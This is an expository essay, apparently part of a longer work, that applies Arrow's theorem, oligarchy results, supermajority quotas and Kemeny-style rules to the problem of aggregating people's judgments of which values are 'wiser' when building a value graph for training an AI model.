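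| S wins on | Everyone accepts | So S also wins on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C→B | B→A | C→A |
| C→A | B→C | B→A |
| B→A | A→C | B→C |
| B→C | A→B | A→C |
| A→C | C→B | A→B |
| A→B | C→A | C→B |

This argument proves neutrality without assuming it. With more than three values, it applies to any three of them, and overlapping triples connect all the edges.

**The overlap of two winning coalitions wins.** Suppose S and T both win, and people have these rankings:

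| Membership | Ranking, wisest first | C→B | B→A | C→A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both S and T | A, B, C | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Only S | B, C, A | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Only T | C, A, B | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Neither | C, B, A | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Exactly the members of S support C→B, and exactly the members of T support B→A. The group accepts both edges, so by transitivity it accepts C→A. Only the people in both S and T support that edge, so they form a winning coalition.

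The top three rows show the rankings of the nine people from the running example, held by four, two and three people respectively. If the six supporters of C→B and the seven supporters of B→A both win, then the four people who support both must also win against the other five.

**Adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning.** Suppose S wins and T contains all of S and some other people. Let the members of S rank A over B over C, let the other members of T rank B over A over C, and let everyone else rank B over C over A. Everyone accepts C→B, exactly S accepts B→A, and exactly T accepts C→A. The group accepts C→B and B→A, so it must also accept C→A, which means T wins.

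A filter is a collection of sets that excludes the empty set, contains the overlap of any two of its sets, and contains every larger set that includes one of them. If the winning coalitions in a finite group form a filter, the result is an oligarchy. The overlap of all the winning coalitions, called O, also wins, because there are finitely many coalitions and the overlap of any two winning ones wins. O isn't empty, because the empty coalition loses. Every winning coalition contains O, and every coalition that contains O wins, so the group accepts an edge exactly when all members of O do. This proves the Oligarchy Theorem for transitivity.

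**Exactly one of two complementary coalitions wins.** Suppose the members of S rank A over B and everyone else ranks B over A. If we also require completeness, the group must accept B→A or A→B. S wins if it accepts B→A, and the people outside S win if it accepts A→B. They can't both win, because their overlap is empty. A filter with this extra property is an ultrafilter.

**A finite group has a dictator.** Take any winning coalition with at least two members and split it into two parts, P and Q. Either P wins or its complement does. If the complement wins, so does its overlap with the original coalition, which is Q. So one of the two parts always wins. Starting with a group of nine, we can keep the winning part and split it roughly in half again until one person remains, which takes at most four cuts. Every coalition that includes this person wins, and every other coalition loses because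 its complement includes them. The collective graph is therefore always a copy of this person's graph.

The last step fails for an infinite group, where the splitting may never end. *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) proves that for any set of voters, finite or infinite, the subsets that control the election form an ultrafilter, and then derives Arrow's theorem for finite groups. Some ultrafilters on infinite sets have no single controlling member, but Nagai and Ono note a result by Herzberg and Eckert that dictatorship is inevitable under some conditions even in infinite populations. Any group that a developer could survey is finite, though the number of values can be infinite without affecting the theorems.

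The same reasoning shows that majority voting among three people can't guarantee transitivity. Any two of the three form a winning coalition. If transitivity were guaranteed, the overlap of {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which is {2}, would also have to win, and so would the overlap of {2} and {1, 3}. That last overlap is empty, so the group would have to accept edges that nobody supports.

### How little it takes to get an oligarchy or a dictator

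Transitivity is both contagious and implicative, so preserving it forces an oligarchy even when graphs need not be complete. Conversely, every oligarchy preserves transitivity, because if all its members accept x→y and y→z, and each of their graphs is transitive, then they all accept x→z. The group can leave values uncompared, but each oligarch can veto any edge.

Anonymity requires the oligarchy to include everyone, which leaves only the intersection rule. For the nine people in the example, that rule gives a graph with no edges. An oligarchy of the group of four and the group of three would accept only B→A, the one comparison they agree on.

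Allowing intransitive ties doesn't avoid the problem either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that rules that keep Arrow's other conditions but require only strict collective preferences to be transitive are also oligarchies, in which the group never strictly prefers an option if any oligarch strictly prefers the alternative.

Connectedness has all three features, so it forces a dictatorship by itself. In a value graph it means that if two values are both wiser than a third, the graph must compare them with each other. For example, if candour and autonomy both improve on comfort, a developer will want to know which of them the model should follow. Suppose everyone agrees on B→A and B→C, while one coalition accepts A→C and everyone else accepts C→A. The group must accept one of the disputed edges, so one coalition wins, just as in the completeness step. The intersection rule would accept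 neither edge, which is why oligarchies with several members fail to preserve connectedness.

Adding any disjunctive property to transitivity also produces a dictator, as long as the graphs remain varied enough for the proof. Endriss and Grandi use this to simplify or strengthen several earlier results:

- Doyle and Wellman (1991) required the group to compare two options whenever at least one member does. Dictatorship follows.
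- Pini and colleagues (2009) let people submit any incomplete rankings but required the collective ranking to have a best or a worst option. Dictatorship follows here too.
- Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003) replaced completeness with negative transitivity and found acceptable rules. Endriss and Grandi show that this replacement makes no difference, so the credit must go to another change that Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann made, a substantial weakening of independence.

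A developer who requires a transitive graph with at least one edge gets a dictatorship, even without asking for a ranking. Suppose one coalition submits only B→A and everyone else submits only A→B. Groundedness rules out all other edges, so the group must accept one of these two, and one of the two coalitions wins.

### Is "wiser than" transitive?

Klingefjord and colleagues assume a degree of transitivity in the moral graph. If one person votes for B→A and another for A→D, they want both votes to count in favour of D. They write that the assumption seems to hold for at least one step, and cite a survey of their participants. Each participant saw their own value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. This is weak evidence for transitivity, because nobody asked them whether the wisest of the three values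 was also wiser than the least wise.

Under their definition, someone who has learned to choose by the wiser of two values no longer needs the other. This doesn't settle whether B→A and A→C together imply B→C. Suppose a doctor finds candour (A) wiser than comfort (B) because a plain account relieves the dread that soothing words only cover up. The doctor then finds autonomy (C) wiser than candour because letting patients choose what to ask balances plain speech against their readiness to hear it. But some patients ask nothing, so they get no plain account, their dread remains, and the doctor needs comfort again. The doctor therefore accepts B→A and A→C but has reason to reject B→C.

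One could answer that the doctor was wrong about autonomy. If candour mattered partly because it relieved dread, a value that leaves the dread in place hasn't balanced candour adequately. The disagreement is about how much of what the other value did a wiser value must also do. If it must do everything important, "wiser than" is transitive. If it only has to deal with what stood out when someone compared the two, transitivity can fail.

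Philosophers have a similar dispute about "better than". Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, uses spectrum arguments to question whether it is transitive. A typical one starts with a short period of agony. A slightly milder pain that lasts much longer seems worse, and repeating this step produces a series in which each pain seems worse than the one before. The series ends with an extremely long but mild ache, which many people would still prefer to the agony. If all these judgments are right, "worse than" isn't transitive.

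Temkin connects this problem with the view that goodness is essentially comparative. *Essentially Comparative Concepts* (Dancy, 2005) describes the underlying idea that the factors relevant to comparing two alternatives may depend on which alternatives are being compared. The doctor's judgments fit this description because relief from dread matters when comparing candour with comfort but not when comparing autonomy with candour.

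In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield rejects Temkin's inference. He uses the example of a fine meal, whose value might depend partly on which other meals were available. We can keep transitivity in such a case by treating the same meal as a different option when the alternatives are different. That is hard to do in a value graph, which has one point for each value and combines votes on different pairs. Even if "wiser than" is transitive when all the values are considered together, votes on separate pairs may not be.

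In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) constructs versions of the spectrum arguments that mix good and bad experiences. He shows that these versions force opponents of transitivity to call something good worse than something that isn't good, unless they give up the notion of good altogether. He considers it impossible for something good to be worse than something that isn't, so he rejects the spectrum arguments. His reply may not apply to "wiser than" as Klingefjord and colleagues define it, because their definition only compares values with one another and has no separate standard for when a value is wise.

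People can also submit cycles without meaning to reject transitivity. Experiments that asked about options pair by pair often found cyclical preferences. In 1954 Kenneth May explained this by supposing that people prefer whichever option does better on more criteria. Someone who compares candour, comfort and autonomy by their effects on trust, distress and dignity could then have cyclical preferences for the same reason that three voters can in Condorcet's paradox, with the three criteria in place of the voters.

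Arrow's theorem still applies if some people's graphs aren't transitive. Collective rationality requires the group's graph to be transitive only when everyone's individual graph is, and the proof uses only those profiles. To avoid the theorem by relaxing transitivity, a developer has to stop requiring it of the collective graph.

This has a practical cost. Arrow defended transitivity partly on the ground that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path it takes, an idea that Charles Plott developed in 1973. Suppose a developer uses the nine people's majority verdicts and compares the values in stages:

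| Compared at the start | Majority winner | Compared with | Final choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candour and comfort | Candour | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Comfort and autonomy | Comfort | Candour | Candour |
| Autonomy and candour | Autonomy | Comfort | Comfort |

Whoever sets the order of comparisons picks the winner. Plott also showed that transitive strict collective preferences are enough to prevent this, even without full transitivity. But Gibbard found oligarchies under this weaker condition.

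### Is it complete?

Completeness is harder to defend. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people about parenting, and three values came up: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants thought moving from discipline to curiosity could be a gain in wisdom, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other. Moving between those two would mean deciding that something else matters, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a "shift in focus". By their definition, such values have no edge between them, however carefully people think. They report leaving out similar unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time.

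An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, suggests that such values need not be tied. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Likewise, a slightly better way of igniting curiosity need not be wiser than fostering a healthy family environment. If so, adding edges both ways to represent a tie would misdescribe how the two values compare.

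Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes incomparability from three conditions that resemble it: parity, indeterminacy and noncomparability. Two items are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. A comparison is indeterminate when it has no definite answer, and items are noncomparable when comparing them doesn't make sense. A value graph represents all of these, as well as comparisons nobody has considered, with a missing edge. A developer might respond differently to each, for example by collecting more votes only when people haven't yet considered the comparison.

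Some hard comparisons leave no gap, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the philosopher James Griffin counts two values as incommensurable when one trumps the other, meaning that any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. People can easily rank such values even though no rate of exchange exists between them.

If "wiser than" is incomplete, Arrow's original theorem doesn't apply to value graphs, but the Oligarchy Theorem still does. The proof for transitivity needs complete rankings only as possible inputs. As long as some people might rank all the values, a rule has to work for profiles in which everyone does.

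### Can every profile occur?

There are 13 ways to rank three values if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles (combinations of their rankings), and nine people can produce more than ten billion. Arrow required a rule to cover every profile, but he accepted that prior knowledge can justify covering fewer. If the options are ways of dividing a pie and everyone is known to be selfish, a rule needn't cover profiles in which someone prefers a smaller piece for themselves.

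Developers rarely know this much about people's values. They might expect nobody to call flattery wiser than candour, and so ignore profiles in which someone does. Excluding those profiles usually won't avoid Arrow's theorem, because a typical proof needs unrestricted rankings of only three options. The theorem can still apply when people agree about dozens of values, if they might rank three others in any order.

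Arrow's theorem requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, which makes sense for voters because people can change their minds. Susan Hurley argued that the theorem doesn't apply when one person weighs several moral values against each other. Each value can rank a given set of alternatives in only one way, so there is no reason to demand a method that covers other rankings.

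A developer who runs a survey once gets only one profile, and might ask why other possible profiles matter. The economist Ian Little raised a similar objection in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, we can expect a new social ranking, but it needn't have any particular relation to the old one. Independence does require a relation, because the social ranking of two values must stay the same whenever each person's comparison of them stays the same.

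Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, responded in 1976 with impossibility theorems for a single profile. They replaced independence with a form of neutrality, which requires the group to treat two pairs of options the same way if people's preferences over them have the same pattern. Paul Samuelson ridiculed this condition because it would stop a group from considering anything about the options except people's preferences. A developer who sets a higher quota for "comfort is wiser than candour" than for the reverse violates it, and may have good reason to. Developers still have practical reasons to consider other profiles. For example, to learn how much the target depends on a few mistaken reports, a developer has to see what the rule would do with corrected ones.

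Restricting the domain can also change what it means to have a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest, so he is always in the majority. That makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows others. In an unrestricted domain, a dictator can't be only a follower, because in some profiles he disagrees with everyone else and still gets his way.

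Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that information about contexts and how values fit together could overcome some of the impasses in social choice theory. Recording the context of each edge could prevent disagreements that arise only because people have different situations in mind, and so make cycles less common. But it doesn't remove the problem by itself, because Arrow's theorem still applies to the graph for a single context if that graph contains three values that people might rank in any order.

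Arrow's theorem shows that every rule short of a dictatorship breaks at least one condition in some profile or, for independence, between some pair of profiles, but it doesn't show how common these failures are. For majority voting among three people with strict rankings of three options, there are 6³ = 216 profiles. A cycle appears only when the three people hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. Each set can be distributed among them in six ways, so 12 profiles, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle. The share of surveys that end in a cycle could be far smaller if people tend to agree, and much larger if they split evenly into three camps with rankings like ABC, BCA and CAB.

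If majority voting on the reports a developer has collected gives a ranking, the fact that other sets of reports would have given a cycle is no evidence that this ranking misrepresents the group. Arrow's theorem therefore does not support the conclusion, for which the political scientist William Riker is known, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion.

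## Can the group leave some comparisons undecided?

The nine people's majority graph has a cycle, with candour (A) over comfort (B), comfort over autonomy (C), and autonomy over candour. The cycle depends on all three comparisons, so dropping any one would remove it. A group might therefore give up completeness and accept only comparisons with strong support.

### Accepting only what everyone accepts

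Among oligarchies, the intersection rule leaves the most comparisons undecided. Like every oligarchy, it preserves transitivity, and it treats all participants and all edges alike.

No other quota rule can guarantee transitivity, even if different edges have different quotas between 1 and n. In their paper on quota rules, Dietrich and List work out when a group is sure to accept whatever follows from its other judgments. For three values, their condition is

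q(x→y) + q(y→z) ≥ n + q(x→z).

If x→y and y→z each just reach their quotas, as few as q(x→y) + q(y→z) − n people may accept both. That number must be enough for x→z, so q(x→y) + q(y→z) − n ≥ q(x→z). The same reasoning applied to x→z and z→y gives q(x→z) + q(z→y) − n ≥ q(x→y). Adding the two inequalities gives q(y→z) + q(z→y) ≥ 2n, which is possible only if both quotas are n.

The drawback is that each participant has a veto, although, as Endriss and Grandi observe, no participant can use it to force the group to accept an edge. In the group of nine, the two people who rank comfort first block even B→A, the best-supported edge. The group therefore ends up with an empty graph, which is transitive but gives a developer nothing to train a model on.

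People can also veto an edge without meaning to. Someone who has never compared candour with comfort blocks B→A just as someone who rejects it does. A developer could count only the people who compared the two values, but then even requiring unanimity among them doesn't prevent cycles. Suppose one person submits only B→A, another only C→B and a third only A→C. Everyone who compared a given pair agrees about it, but the three edges form a cycle.

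### Ruling out cycles

A developer may need only a graph without cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. A value is unbeaten if the graph has no edge from it to a wiser one. A finite graph without cycles always has at least one unbeaten value, because a path along its edges can't repeat a value and so must end. The model can then act on an unbeaten value.

To see how high a quota q must be to prevent cycles, consider a cycle of k edges:

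1. The group accepts the whole cycle only if each edge has at least q supporters, which takes at least kq acceptances in total.
2. A person whose graph has no cycles accepts at most k − 1 of these edges, so n people supply at most n(k − 1) acceptances.
3. If kq is greater than n(k − 1), there aren't enough acceptances. Any quota above n(k − 1)/k therefore prevents cycles of k edges.

Ruling out longer cycles requires a higher quota. With m values, the longest cycle that visits no value twice has m edges, so the quota must exceed n(m − 1)/m. This means the group can accept an edge only if fewer than n/m people fail to accept it.

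| Values | People | Lowest safe quota | Non-supporters an edge can have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 500 | 334 | 166 |
| 10 | 500 | 451 | 49 |
| 85 | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

For the nine people, a quota of seven leaves only B→A, so candour and autonomy are both unbeaten and comfort is not.

Any lower quota can produce a cycle. For example, 500 people could be split into 85 groups of five or six, with each group rejecting a different edge in a ring of 85 values and accepting the rest. Every person's graph would be acyclic, but every edge would have at least 494 supporters, so a quota of 494 would accept the whole ring.

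With 85 values, an edge needs support from more than 98.8% of participants, however many there are. If a comparison is correct and each of 500 people independently has a 98% chance of recognising this, the group would accept the edge only about 6.5% of the time, because six errors are enough to exclude it. A developer can lower the quota by comparing fewer values in each context, since a cycle within one context can't be longer than the number of values compared there.

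Unequal quotas give some further freedom. Craven (1971) and Ferejohn and Grether (1974) found conditions under which supermajority voting produces acyclic preferences. Dietrich and List extended these results to judgments and to quotas that differ between propositions. For graphs, their condition is that the quotas along any cycle of k edges must add up to more than n(k − 1). Equivalently, the numbers of non-supporters allowed on the edges of a cycle must add up to less than n. With nine people, that total can be at most eight. Equal quotas of seven allow two non-supporters per edge, or six on a three-edge cycle, so a developer could allow two more by lowering the quota for B→A to five. A bare majority could then establish that candour is wiser than comfort, while the reverse would still take seven people.

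### Vetoes return when there are many values

Once there are as many values as people, the only equal quota guaranteed to prevent cycles is unanimity, which gives everyone a veto. Treating people unequally doesn't remove every veto. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, study graphs in which an edge means that one argument attacks another. They prove that if there are at least as many arguments as people, every neutral and independent rule that prevents cycles gives at least one person a veto over all edges.

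The idea of the proof carries over to values. If nobody has such a veto, then for each person there is a winning coalition that doesn't include them. Suppose a cycle has n edges, one for each person, and each edge is accepted by exactly the members of a winning coalition that leaves out that edge's person. Each person then doesn't accept at least one edge, so nobody's graph contains a cycle, but the group accepts all n edges.

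The result depends on neutrality. For two people and two values, Chen and Endriss give a rule that accepts one edge if either person does and the reverse edge only if both do. This rule never produces a cycle, and neither person can veto both edges.

Giving one person a veto is always enough to prevent cycles, because the collective graph is then part of that person's own acyclic graph. A group could, for instance, accept an edge when a majority and one designated person both accept it. Chen and Endriss find rules of this type more attractive than oligarchies but still unfair. The nine people's example shows how much power the veto can carry:

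| Ranking of the person with the veto | Edges the group accepts | Unbeaten value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B over C | C→B, B→A | Candour |
| B over C over A | A→C, C→B | Comfort |
| C over A over B | B→A, A→C | Autonomy |

The designated person can only block edges, but in each case their favourite is the only unbeaten value. A developer that reserves a veto for its own staff can expect the same effect when the participants' majorities form a cycle.

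### Filling in the edges that transitivity requires

A quota that prevents cycles doesn't guarantee transitivity. Suppose the nine people hold these rankings instead:

| Number of people | Ranking, wisest first | C→B | B→A | C→A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | A over B over C | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | B over C over A | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | C over A over B | Reject | Accept | Reject |
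| Supporters | | 7 | 7 | 5 |

With a quota of seven, the group accepts that candour is wiser than comfort and that comfort is wiser than autonomy, but not that candour is wiser than autonomy. Two people don't support the first comparison, and two others don't support the second. None of these four supports the third, so it falls short of the quota.

The developer could afterwards add the missing edge, along with every other edge x→z where a route of accepted edges leads from x to z. This can't create a cycle. If it did, replacing each added edge with its route would produce a cycle in the original graph, which had none.

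But the completed rule is no longer independent, because the group's comparison of candour with autonomy can change when people move only comfort. Suppose the five people in the first row change their ranking to A over C over B. The same five people still accept C→A, but C→B now has only two supporters. No route then leads from C to A, so the developer doesn't add C→A.

Completion can also overrule large majorities. For example, if 500 people judge a chain of 84 edges through 85 values, and a different five people reject each edge, then every edge has 495 supporters. The group accepts the whole chain, and completion adds an edge from the first value to the last. Only 80 people accept every edge. Each of the other 420 rejects one edge, so they could all consistently rank the first value above the last. The group would then adopt a comparison that 84% of its members reject.

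### The same trade-off for judgments

Supermajority rules keep yes-or-no judgments consistent in the same way. Suppose no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more than k members. List shows that the group's verdicts are always consistent if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the participants. For the fasting request, k is three, so each proposition needs more than two thirds of the group. In a group of three, that means everyone. The three people agree on none of the propositions, so the assistant gets no policy.

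A larger group might accept both premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Seven of nine people could accept "this request risks injury" and seven could accept "if it risks injury, refuse", while only five accept "refuse". The group's verdicts are then consistent, but they leave out a conclusion that follows from them. The developer can leave "refuse" out of the policy document, but a model that reasons from the document will probably draw that conclusion anyway, even if the group wanted to leave the question undecided.

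If the group must accept what follows from its judgments, oligarchies return. Gärdenfors, the critic of completeness, himself proved that dropping it leads to weak oligarchies. In a weak oligarchy, the agreement of a certain subgroup is enough for the group to accept a proposition, though it may not be necessary. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, prove under milder conditions that this agreement is necessary too. Their theorem covers path-connected and even-number-negatable agendas, which include rankings of three or more values. On these agendas, the oligarchies are the only rules that satisfy all of the following:

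- The rule handles every profile of complete and consistent judgments.
- The rule is independent.
- If all participants submit the same set of judgments, the group adopts it.
- The group's judgments are deductively closed.

The theorem doesn't require the group's judgments to be complete or even consistent. Adding anonymity leaves only the unanimity rule, and adding completeness instead leaves only dictatorships. The fasting agenda isn't path-connected, but a companion theorem in the same paper covers it by strengthening independence to systematicity. List explains that completeness contributes little to the original dictatorship proof. Without it, the proof still works with minor changes up to the last step, where the smallest winning coalition may now have several members.

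### Acting where the target has a gap

Some groups can leave questions undecided. In *Collective Wisdom*, List gives the examples of the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers, which set high thresholds for decisions and often have to suspend judgment. He contrasts them with an expert panel on air pollution that may have to give a firm answer to every question put to it. An AI model talking to a patient is more like the panel because it has to reply somehow. If its reply avoids the prognosis, it puts comfort ahead of candour, whether or not the graph ranks the two.

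A gap does no harm when the unbeaten values lead to the same reply. With a quota of seven, the original nine people leave candour and autonomy unbeaten. If the patient asks how long they have to live, both values support a plain answer. The gap matters when the patient asks nothing, because candour supports raising the subject and autonomy supports waiting. If the model asks what the patient wants to know, it is already following autonomy, even though the question seems neutral. A gap is also harmless when participants have considered two values and agree that neither is wiser, because the model can then choose either without going against anyone's judgment.

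In other cases someone has to supply a default. Dietrich and List mention a type of oligarchy, studied by Nehring and Puppe, that falls back on a fixed answer whenever the oligarchs disagree about a proposition. For rankings, filling gaps one pair at a time can create a cycle. Suppose all nine people agree that autonomy is wiser than candour but disagree about where comfort belongs, and the developer's default ranking is candour over comfort over autonomy. The default fills the two gaps by putting candour over comfort and comfort over autonomy, which forms a cycle with the unanimous judgment that autonomy is wiser than candour.

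A safer method builds a full ranking around the accepted edges. The developer puts an unbeaten value first, removes it from the graph, and repeats this with the remaining values, using the default only to choose between several unbeaten values. This always works if the graph has no cycles, but it violates independence and gives considerable power to whoever writes the default. When B→A is the only accepted edge, three rankings are compatible with it: A over B over C, A over C over B, and C over A over B. Whoever writes the default decides whether candour or autonomy comes first, and can choose candour even though five of the nine people think autonomy is wiser.

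If nobody writes a default, the model's other training determines what it does, and the results may be erratic. A model that treats a missing edge as permission to switch could move from candour to autonomy and later from autonomy to comfort, because neither pair has an edge. It would then follow comfort instead of candour, against the only comparison the group accepted. To prevent this, the developer can restrict the model to unbeaten values or make it keep its first choice throughout a conversation.

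The right quota depends on which mistake is worse. List considers a group of ten whose members each judge a factual claim correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. Under the unanimity rule, the group accepts a true claim with probability 0.006, but it almost never accepts a false one. If value comparisons can be correct or incorrect in a similar way, a high quota makes sense for edges that would do serious damage if wrong, such as the one ranking comfort above candour. But leaving this edge out of the graph protects patients only if the model tells them the facts by default, and earlier training may have inclined it to soothe them instead.

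## Can comparisons be settled together instead of one by one?

High quotas leave gaps in the ranking because they decide each comparison separately. A developer who wants a complete ranking can instead give up independence, so that the group's verdict on candour (A) and autonomy (C) may depend on what people think about comfort (B). List considers this arguably the most compelling way around the impossibility theorems. Giving up neutrality alone usually isn't enough, because several of the theorems don't assume it.

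### What independence protects

Independent rules are simple, and nobody can sway the verdict on one issue by misreporting their view of another. Under these rules, the verdict on one comparison also doesn't depend on which others the survey includes. Five of the nine people in the running example put autonomy above candour, so majority voting ranks autonomy higher whether or not the survey includes comfort.

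The drawback is that independent rules ignore how comparisons limit one another. But independence can be more or less strict. List describes a general version by Franz Dietrich, in which the designers of a rule state which propositions are relevant to which. The verdict on each proposition may then depend only on people's views of the propositions relevant to it. Ordinary independence is the special case in which each proposition is relevant only to itself.

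Relaxing the one-by-one requirement only slightly may achieve nothing. Endriss and Grandi define rules that decide whether to accept an edge x→y by looking at all the edges that start at x. One such rule accepts the best-supported edge leading away from each value. For the nine people, it accepts B→A (7 supporters, against 3 for B→C), C→B (6, against 4 for C→A) and A→C (5, against 2 for A→B), which is the same cycle that majority voting produced.

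### The ranking with the fewest disagreements

In 1959, John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that is closest to the ones people submitted. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, and Kemeny's rule minimises the total distance to all participants. With three values there are only six rankings to check:

| Ranking, wisest first | Disagree about A and B | Disagree about B and C | Disagree about A and C | Total |
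| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |

The group therefore ranks candour over comfort over autonomy. Any ranking has to disagree with at least the minority on each pair, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 disagreements. Each majority it overrides adds that majority's margin to the total. The winning ranking overrides only the 5 to 4 majority for autonomy over candour, which adds one disagreement and brings the total to 10. In a graph where each edge points from the value the majority prefers to the other value, the method removes all cycles by reversing the set of edges with the smallest total margin.

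The five people who put autonomy above candour lose that comparison, although they would have won it if the survey had left out comfort. They would also win it if the two people who rank comfort over autonomy over candour moved comfort below autonomy. The majorities would then form the ranking autonomy over candour over comfort, and Kemeny's rule would return it, even though nobody had changed how they ranked autonomy against candour.

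Whether this is acceptable depends on what the reports represent. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, mention a statistical justification based on the Mallows model, which assumes that one ranking is correct and that each additional disagreement with it reduces a report's probability by a constant factor. If that factor is one half, the nine reports are four times as likely when A over B over C is correct as when C over A over B is, because they disagree with the first ranking two fewer times in total. On this view, the large majorities on the other two pairs are good evidence that the narrow majority is mistaken.

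But only the four who already put candour above autonomy accept both C→B and B→A. If the reports express settled values instead of error-prone estimates, the other majorities give the five no reason to change their minds.

Kemeny's rule never overrides a unanimous comparison. Suppose all n people rank x above y, but a proposed ranking puts y above x, with other values in between. We could move x to just above y, or y to just below x. Either change removes n disagreements about x and y, but may add some about each value z in between. Nobody ranks both y above z and z above x, because they would then have to rank y above x. So for each z, at most n people hold either view, and the net numbers of disagreements the two changes add about z sum to zero or less. The total reductions from the two changes therefore sum to at least 2n, so at least one change improves the ranking.

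The rule extends to yes-or-no judgments if we count the propositions on which two sets of judgments differ. It always gives complete and consistent results and treats all people alike, but it can return several tied results, as *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) notes. This happens with the three people who judged the fasting request. Each person's own set of judgments has a total of four disagreements with the group's, and the only other consistent set has five, so these three sets tie. A developer who needs one policy has to favour a person, favour a proposition or draw lots.

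Unanimity is also less secure for judgments. Suppose an assistant should refuse if at least one of three reasons applies, and three people all want it to refuse, each for a different reason. If the agenda lists each reason once, the results with the fewest total disagreements include refusal. If it lists four equivalent versions of each reason, rejecting everything produces 15 disagreements, while accepting refusal and all four versions of one reason produces 16. The group then rejects a conclusion that everyone accepts, only because the agenda repeats the reasons.

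### Choosing which questions come first

In premise-based voting, people vote on the reasons, and the conclusion is derived from the majority results. In the fasting case, majorities accept that the request risks injury and that the assistant should refuse if it does, so the assistant refuses. In conclusion-based voting, people vote only on whether to refuse. Two of the three vote no, so the assistant provides the plan, and the group takes no position on the reasons. That leaves little guidance for a riskier request, because person 2 objects to refusing dangerous requests, while person 3 voted no only because they think this one is safe.

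Premise-based voting requires someone to choose the premises. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, use the atomic propositions, which here are "this request risks injury" and "refuse". The rule connecting them then becomes the conclusion, and the result changes:

| Verdicts settled by majority | Derived verdict | Who holds all three verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
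| It risks injury; if it does, refuse | Refuse | Person 1 |
| It risks injury; do not refuse | Reject "if it risks injury, refuse" | Person 2 |
| If it risks injury, refuse; do not refuse | It does not risk injury | Person 3 |

In the last row, the group treats its own reluctance to refuse as evidence that a fast is safe. This is a strange way to reason, but the votes alone don't rule it out, so the developer has to decide which propositions are reasons and which are conclusions. There may be no basis for that decision in a value graph, where every proposition has the form "y is wiser than x".

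The premises also have to determine the conclusion. If a majority thought the request was safe, the rule "if it risks injury, refuse" wouldn't determine whether to refuse it. The developer could avoid this gap by asking about "refuse if and only if it risks injury" instead.

Sequential rules generalise this approach. They take the propositions in a fixed order and adopt the majority verdict on each one, unless earlier verdicts already settle it. For the nine people, the pair that comes last loses its majority verdict:

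- If A and C come last, the ranking is A over B over C.
- If B and C come last, it is C over A over B.
- If A and B come last, it is B over C over A.

According to List, an order can reflect real differences in status, such as the priority of constitutional principles over ordinary laws, but whoever sets the order can manipulate the result.

With four values, settling pairs in a fixed order can even override a unanimous comparison. Suppose three people submit the rankings DABC, CDAB and BCDA. Majorities of two put A over B, B over C and C over D. If the group settles these pairs first, it has to put A over D, although all three people put D over A.

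*Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) defines a ranked agenda rule, which takes the best-supported propositions first. For the nine people, the rule accepts A over B, which has seven supporters, and then B over C, which has six, so it gives the same ranking as Kemeny's rule. Nobody has to choose an order except to break ties. The rule also preserves every unanimous verdict, because it takes these first and they can't contradict one another when each participant accepts them all.

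The two rules can differ when cycles share a comparison. Suppose keeping a majority with a margin of five would mean overriding two others with margins of three each. Kemeny's rule overrides the larger majority because its margin is less than the combined six of the other two, while the ranked agenda rule keeps it. A developer who worries most about overriding strong agreement might prefer the ranked agenda rule.

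### When the reasons defeat a unanimous conclusion

Premise-based voting has a more serious problem than its dependence on the premises. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) imagines three judges deciding whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires payment if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused the damage.

| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
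| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Premise-based voting awards damages, although every judge would deny them. Nehring calls this the Paretian dilemma, after the Pareto principle that a group should choose what all its members prefer. In the doctrinal paradox, the outcome overrides a majority, which one might defend as something a group must accept to have reasons for its decisions at all, but here it overrides every judge. The judges' opinions may also be common knowledge, in which case the panel can't claim to know something its members don't.

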